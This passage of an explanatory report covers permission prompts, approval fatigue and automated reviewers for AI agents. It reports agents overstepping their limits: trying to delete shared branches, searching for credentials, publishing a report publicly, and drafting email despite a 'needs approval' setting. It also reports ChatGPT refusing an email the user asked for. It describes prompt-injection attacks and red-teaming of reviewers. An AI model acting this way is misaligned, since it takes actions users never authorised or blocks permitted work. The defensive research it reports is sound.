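| **Read recent bank transactions** | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| **Post publicly that the user is travelling** | 21% | 30% | 48% |
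| **Buy a $25 airport lounge pass** | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| **Read private messages** | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| **All seven** | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unnecessary ones, so they were evidently reading the requests. Their overall approval rate works out to about 73%, which alone would not show this difference. They spent roughly eight seconds on each decision.

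The automated reviewer cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and still sent participants all seven extra actions for approval. They approved slightly more of those actions than people who had to answer every prompt did. Fewer prompts did not make people more selective here, although the sessions lasted only a few minutes, which left little time for fatigue to develop.

People who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was acting. They then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they saw. Including the extra actions that a "never" rule had already blocked, 60% went ahead, compared with 40% when people approved everything by hand. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the three arrangements differed in too many ways to establish this. Yan also recruited some participants specifically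 for the rules group after the first random assignment.

Users wouldn't necessarily regret an action outside their original request. Many would be pleased if an assistant called the airport, for example. But a third of participants let the agent read private messages or permanently delete a work record that had nothing to do with the trip, which is harder to explain as something they would want. They knew it was a simulation, and some might have been stricter with their own messages. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

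### Simulated users

Testing permission prompts on real people for months is slow, so some researchers have simulated the users. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to an agent connected to Gmail under MiniScope. Between 18% and 60% of requests led to a confirmation prompt, depending on the type of user. Someone who makes ten requests a day would be interrupted about two to six times. This is less often than if the agent asked before every method call, but even at the lower rate, users would have to answer prompts regularly.

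Simulated users, not people, answered these prompts, so the results depend on the habits that the researchers gave each type of user. The simulation estimates how often MiniScope would prompt users, but it doesn't measure how many of their answers would be sensible.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways. They tested them in three scenarios with three synthetic responders, programs that simulate users answering the prompts. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security and that help from a language model could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every situation.

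Brigham and colleagues also concluded that designers have to allow for permission fatigue. A system that works well with a responder who considers every question may do badly with one who keeps saying yes. The researchers decide how a synthetic responder behaves, so Janus can test how fatigue would affect a design but cannot measure how soon real people tire of approval requests.

One of the assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the tests showed that a rule suited to the first case might not fit a later one.

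### What makes a prompt worth reading

Prompts should be rare enough that people still notice them. According to Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs actions it classes as low-risk without asking and prompts for riskier ones, such as using the network. Several people interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave the agent more freedom inside a sandbox and required approval only for actions outside it. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

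The results with Yan's automated reviewer suggest that showing fewer prompts is not enough. Each prompt also has to include the detail that the decision depends on. "Allow access to your files?" covers both a packing list and a passport scan. In Wu and colleagues' travel scenarios, participants chose "always share" in 43.9% of decisions about the calendar but only 17.8% of those about online file storage, where the assistant would have fetched travel documents. A prompt about travel data in general would have hidden this difference. Some people read only the file name or the title of a request, so the title should include the recipient, the amount or the file.

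A specific prompt also covers only one decision. In the film-night example, asking about the reply and the deletion separately would have let the user approve one and refuse the other, though it would have required an extra prompt.

The facts in an approval prompt have to come from a source other than the agent. If hidden text has misled the agent, its explanation of why it needs a bank statement may also be misleading, and participants in Wu and colleagues' study shared most of the unnecessary data they believed was necessary. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved an action, and the agent did something the interviewee hadn't expected. A permission checker is a better source because it has the actual call. It can display the recipient's address and the attached file's name, regardless of how the agent describes them. Android follows a similar rule by drawing the permission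 prompt itself.

Accurate details may still mean little to the user, because many tools have technical names that don't make clear whether a call will spend money or delete something. Yan built software in which a language model reads a tool's description and assigns plain labels such as "delete" or "spend". On 100 tools that were new to it, the software got the main action right for 90% but the full set of labels right for only 69%. When Yan simulated rules that forbade each type of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools of the forbidden type. These were ordinary tools with honest descriptions. A malicious developer could write a description meant to produce a harmless label, so a prompt should show both the plain wording and the checked details of the call.

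Approval is most valuable when a mistake is hard to undo, as with a payment or a message to an outside address. The practitioners already examine requests to delete much more closely than requests to read. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the computer's C drive, kept backups so that mistakes could be undone.

People can misjudge which actions are hard to undo. In the attack on the GitHub account, the agent read private repositories, which feels safe because reading changes nothing, and then published what it found. The user may not be able to tell at the reading step that anything is wrong. A prompt before publication that names the public repository and the private material would give the user a last chance to stop the leak.

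Timing matters in ordinary work too. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm a task at points along the way instead of only at the end. A user who sees that the agent has chosen the wrong hotel can correct the choice before the agent plans three days around it. But if the agent stops too often, the user is back to supervising every step.

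A prompt's usefulness also depends on what the software does with the answer. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not just one action. If a programmer refuses to let an agent delete a database table, the agent should not try to empty the table with another command.

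Users should be able to easily withdraw an approval they gave by mistake. Michael and Roesner found that users could not withdraw access to a folder once they had given it to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work. A new session started without the permission, but the old session kept it and could use it again if the user returned to that session. They also reviewed 21 systems proposed by researchers, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

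### Whether people can keep approving

Some people think constant approval requests can't work, however carefully they are designed. tianpan.co compares permission prompts to cookie banners and browser warnings, and calls a request for consent "a security control with a half-life". On this view, each prompt leaves the user with less attention for the next, and an agent produces prompts far faster than a website does. The log still shows each click as a decision, even if the user gave it little thought. Wu and colleagues consider automatic decisions necessary because a person who has to approve each piece of data is doing much of the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

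Some decisions depend on things only the user knows. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages an inbox. Someone who may or may not be a relative writes to ask for the details of a family reunion. The message contains no obvious attack, and a better language model would not necessarily know whether the user has a cousin by that name, so without an approval prompt the agent would have to guess.

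In Yan's study, participants who saw every action stopped 60% of those outside the request and allowed nearly all the necessary ones. This is far better than approving everything, but too weak to be the only defence against an attacker, who can try again. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% refused blanket permissions and preferred to be asked each time.

The two sides disagree less about the family reunion request than about the many requests that come before it. Wu and colleagues would still have the user decide when software is uncertain, and Brigham and colleagues found that help from a language model could make the user's part easier. After answering requests to open the inbox, read the message and find the invitation, the user may approve sending the address to a stranger without looking at the name.

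## Letting software decide on the user's behalf

Software can answer some approval prompts itself, which leaves the user more attention for the ones that matter. It can predict the user's answer from earlier ones, or a second model, called an automated reviewer, can judge whether the agent's action fits the user's request. Either way, the software decides on one request at a time, so the agent can work with fewer interruptions without the user having to choose "always allow".

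### Predicting the user's answer

Researchers first tried prediction on phones, including in a 2017 model from Wijesekera and colleagues. But phones have a short, fixed list of permissions. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier predictors could handle only known kinds of data, and that notable ones for voice assistants covered 15. The questions in their own study of an imaginary assistant involved 142 kinds of data.

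Their predictor combines the user's own past answers with those of people who tend to decide alike. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns a list of numbers for each user and each request from who allowed what. It multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. A high total means that this user will probably share the data.
2. The system keeps only the predictions it is confident about, using cut-offs that hold both kinds of error below 5%. These cover 35% of requests.
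3. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the user's past answers as examples, each with the task, the tool and the kind of data. The predictions from step 2 appear alongside them in the same form. The model also receives the user's age range, education and gender, and what the user said about AI and privacy.
4. The language model predicts whether the user would allow the request, and gives a confidence score.

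The filter in step 2 matters because the language model tended to follow the predictions it received even when they were wrong. When Wu and colleagues included all the predictions, accuracy fell.

The predictor was tested on 7,563 answers from 181 participants, using questions it had not seen. Its accuracy depended on how many of the user's earlier tasks it could learn from.

| Earlier tasks with answers | Accuracy | Share of refusals wrongly approved |
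|---|---|---|
| **None** | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| **1 to 4** | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| **4 to 16** | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Participants had allowed 69.3% of these requests, so a program that approved every request would be more accurate than the predictor without any history of the user's answers. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, though, because such a program would also approve everything the user wanted to refuse. A few answers from the user raised the predictor's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

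Wu and colleagues also report that high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate. These covered only 25.9% of requests, so a user who wanted that accuracy would still have to answer about three prompts in four.

The test also left out every answer in which a participant wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Such answers made up more than half of the answers about data the tasks needed. The predictor was therefore tested only on questions that people were willing to settle permanently, which are probably the easier ones.

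### What a wrong approval costs

The accuracy figure counts wrong refusals and wrong approvals equally. The full predictor wrongly refused 14.8% of the requests that participants had allowed and wrongly approved 15.2% of those they had refused. A wrong refusal may lead to another prompt or force the user to restart the task, but after a wrong approval, someone else already has the data. If a user would have refused 20 requests in a month, the predictor would approve about three of them.

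The predictor's accuracy also varied by type of data and by user. For payment details it was right only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused requests that people had allowed. It approved 28.6% of the travel history requests that people had refused. It made no mistakes for 12.7% of users, but it was right only 49% of the time for one user who shared freely in some areas and refused in others. Wu and colleagues suggest setting stricter limits for particular users or subjects and leaving decisions about the most disputed kinds of data to the user.

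The predictor counts as correct when it gives the user's own answer, but nearly all participants had sometimes shared data that a task did not need. A predictor that copied such a user perfectly would also over-share, and the user would lose the chance to notice that, for example, a passport number was about to be shared and stop it. Learning from similar users could also pass the habit on to new users.

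Copying the user's past choices makes sense when the answer is a matter of preference, such as whether a music service may use someone's listening history. But those choices don't determine whether a domestic flight booking needs a passport number. Software that works out which data a task needs could rule out the passport number first, and a predictor could then decide whether to share the remaining data. Wu and colleagues present their predictor as a proof of concept and did not test this combination.

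### How automated reviewers work

An automated reviewer compares each action with what the user asked for, so it doesn't need information about the user's habits. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer one for their coding agents.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read or search need no review in auto mode, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can check and undo later. Most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, go to the reviewer. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it looks again and reasons about the action before deciding.

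The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker's text would arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address. The reviewer never reads the file, but it can still block the call because the user never asked for it. However, the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

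Anthropic's default rules cover more than 20 kinds of action, such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and skipping checks on shared systems. In one case from its records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old working copies of the code), and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. It would also block an agent from searching the computer for other credentials after a login error.

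On large tasks, an agent may hand part of the work to a second agent. The first agent's instructions then take the place of the user's messages, so anything in them looks as if the user authorised it. Anthropic therefore reviews the work when the first agent hands it over and again when the second returns it.

Codex runs in a sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the automatic reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise stop for the user's approval, such as reaching a blocked network address or editing files outside the permitted folders. The reviewer does not change the sandbox's limits. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It is meant to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted places, looking for credentials and causing damage that is hard to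 reverse.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have seen 720 prompts.

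### Published error rates

Each company has published its own figures.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless actions blocked** | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | About 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| **Overreaching actions approved** | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| **Simulated leaks or attacks approved** | 5.7% of 1,000 data leaks | 0.7% of prompt injections |
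| **When the reviewer gives way** | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The two columns don't show which reviewer is better, because the companies used different tests and OpenAI gives no sample sizes. OpenAI's 0.7% covers only three kinds of attack. With deletion and tampering included, OpenAI's reviewer approved 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional cases were not serious.

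The 17% is the most informative figure because it comes from things Claude tried to do, but it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the project's history to do so.

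Anthropic could have missed fewer overreaching actions by interrupting the agent more often. The quick first check alone let through 6.6% of them but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second check reduced the share of harmless calls blocked to about 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions let through to 17%. Anthropic says that auto mode improves on skipping prompts, but is arguably a step back for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

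Actions that skip the reviewer can also do harm. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of 128 ambiguous server-management scenarios in which auto mode's miss rate was 81%. The agent made many risky changes by editing files, which auto mode does not review. The account is second-hand, and the scenarios were chosen to be ambiguous, so the figure can't be taken as the rate for ordinary work.

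### Reviewers compared with people

A 17% miss rate looks different when compared with that of a user who has stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

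The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

This comparison probably overstates the reviewer's advantage over people. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, and clicking quickly let them finish a paid job sooner. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the reviewer's known weakness is judging how far the user's consent extends. The people in Yan's study who decided on every action did far better, although they had only 18 prompts to answer. It is fair to conclude that a reviewer catches obvious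 harm better than a tired or indifferent person does. How it compares with an attentive owner of the code is still unknown.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have been doing different work.

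Anthropic hired the testing company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without a reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The effect of a reviewer is clearer in Codex, where attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and no review, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

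Another company, Apollo Research, attacked the reviewer by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The main improvement was giving the reviewer more facts about the project, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

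### What users could control in mid-2026

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to prompting the user for every action. Michael and Roesner compared 21 such systems on three qualities: little effort for the user, policies with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, which always gives the same answer to the same call. Twelve systems reduced effort, eleven had formally based policies and twelve enforced them deterministically, but no system had all three qualities.

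Conseca spares the user from writing a policy and enforces the policy with ordinary software, but that policy has no formal basis. MiniScope uses a solver to give its policy a formal basis, but the user has to answer prompts. The survey cites a version of Progent from August 2025 and classes it among the systems whose users write structured rules. The May 2026 revision seems closer to having all three qualities, although a person still has to approve expansions. None of the 21 systems came with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

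Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They created new accounts, granted a few permissions, gave the agents tasks under each available setting, and then tried to withdraw access.

Claude let users set each Gmail action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and a record in the browser marked the call as needing no approval. Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Although a draft that the user requested does little harm, the user had chosen to be asked first and could prevent automatic approval only by blocking the action completely.

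The other agents had different gaps. The researchers could permanently end an old Cowork session's access to a folder only through the computer's operating system or by uninstalling the app. Codex clearly labelled its reviewer and left it off by default, but users could only turn it on for all the tools in a session at once. ChatGPT seemed to use automatic checks only to block additional actions. For example, it would not send an email that resembled a prompt injection, even though the researchers had asked it to.

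Michael and Roesner conclude that these products tend to offer either frequent prompts or a reviewer that users can barely see or control. They could not inspect the companies' internal systems, and the products have changed since.

Anthropic has moved further towards using reviewers. It made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026, and on 22 October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, with a first-time notice and a way to switch back to manual approval. These make the reviewer more visible than it was in the researchers' test, but users who never change the setting now get a reviewer instead of a prompt.

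### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

Michael and Roesner favour deterministic enforcement because people can predict its decisions and attackers can't change them by arguing. A reviewer is a language model, so it may answer differently on another day or accept a bad reason. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

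What the reviewer reads affects how easily someone can mislead it. Codex's reviewer can read a tool's results, which gives it more context but exposes it to an attacker's text. Anthropic keeps those results from its reviewer and uses a separate check to warn the agent about suspicious content in them. Neither design fully protects a user who pastes a stranger's email into the request, and Conseca and Progent have the same weakness.

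Fixed rules can't cover every situation. Sending code to a repository is routine if the repository belongs to the team, but a leak if it is public. Someone can write a rule to check for that, but an agent that can run any command has too many other ways to cause the same harm to write a rule for each. In one incident at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the reviewer blocked it.

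Strict rules also frustrate people, who then loosen them. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, including one user whose rule was deterministic but protected almost nothing, because it always allowed a command that started a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

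Products increasingly combine fixed limits with a model that reviews the agent's actions. Claude Code applies the user's rules for blocking actions or asking for approval before the reviewer considers an action, so the reviewer can't override them. Its auto mode also suspends rules that would let the agent run any code. In Codex, the sandbox sets the outer limit and the reviewer handles requests to go beyond it. This order makes sense because the fixed limits still apply when the model makes a mistake. However, it works only as well as the limits people set, and a reviewer doesn't reduce the access that a connector's token grants.

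Rules and reviewers can't supply a fact that only the user knows, such as whether the stranger asking about the family reunion is a relative. A reviewer like Anthropic's wouldn't even see the stranger's email.

OpenAI has kept the user in charge of purchases, which have obvious consequences. In November 2026 it introduced a wallet that lets ChatGPT buy things, described in *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. Before each payment, the user checks the seller, the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent never receives the real card number.
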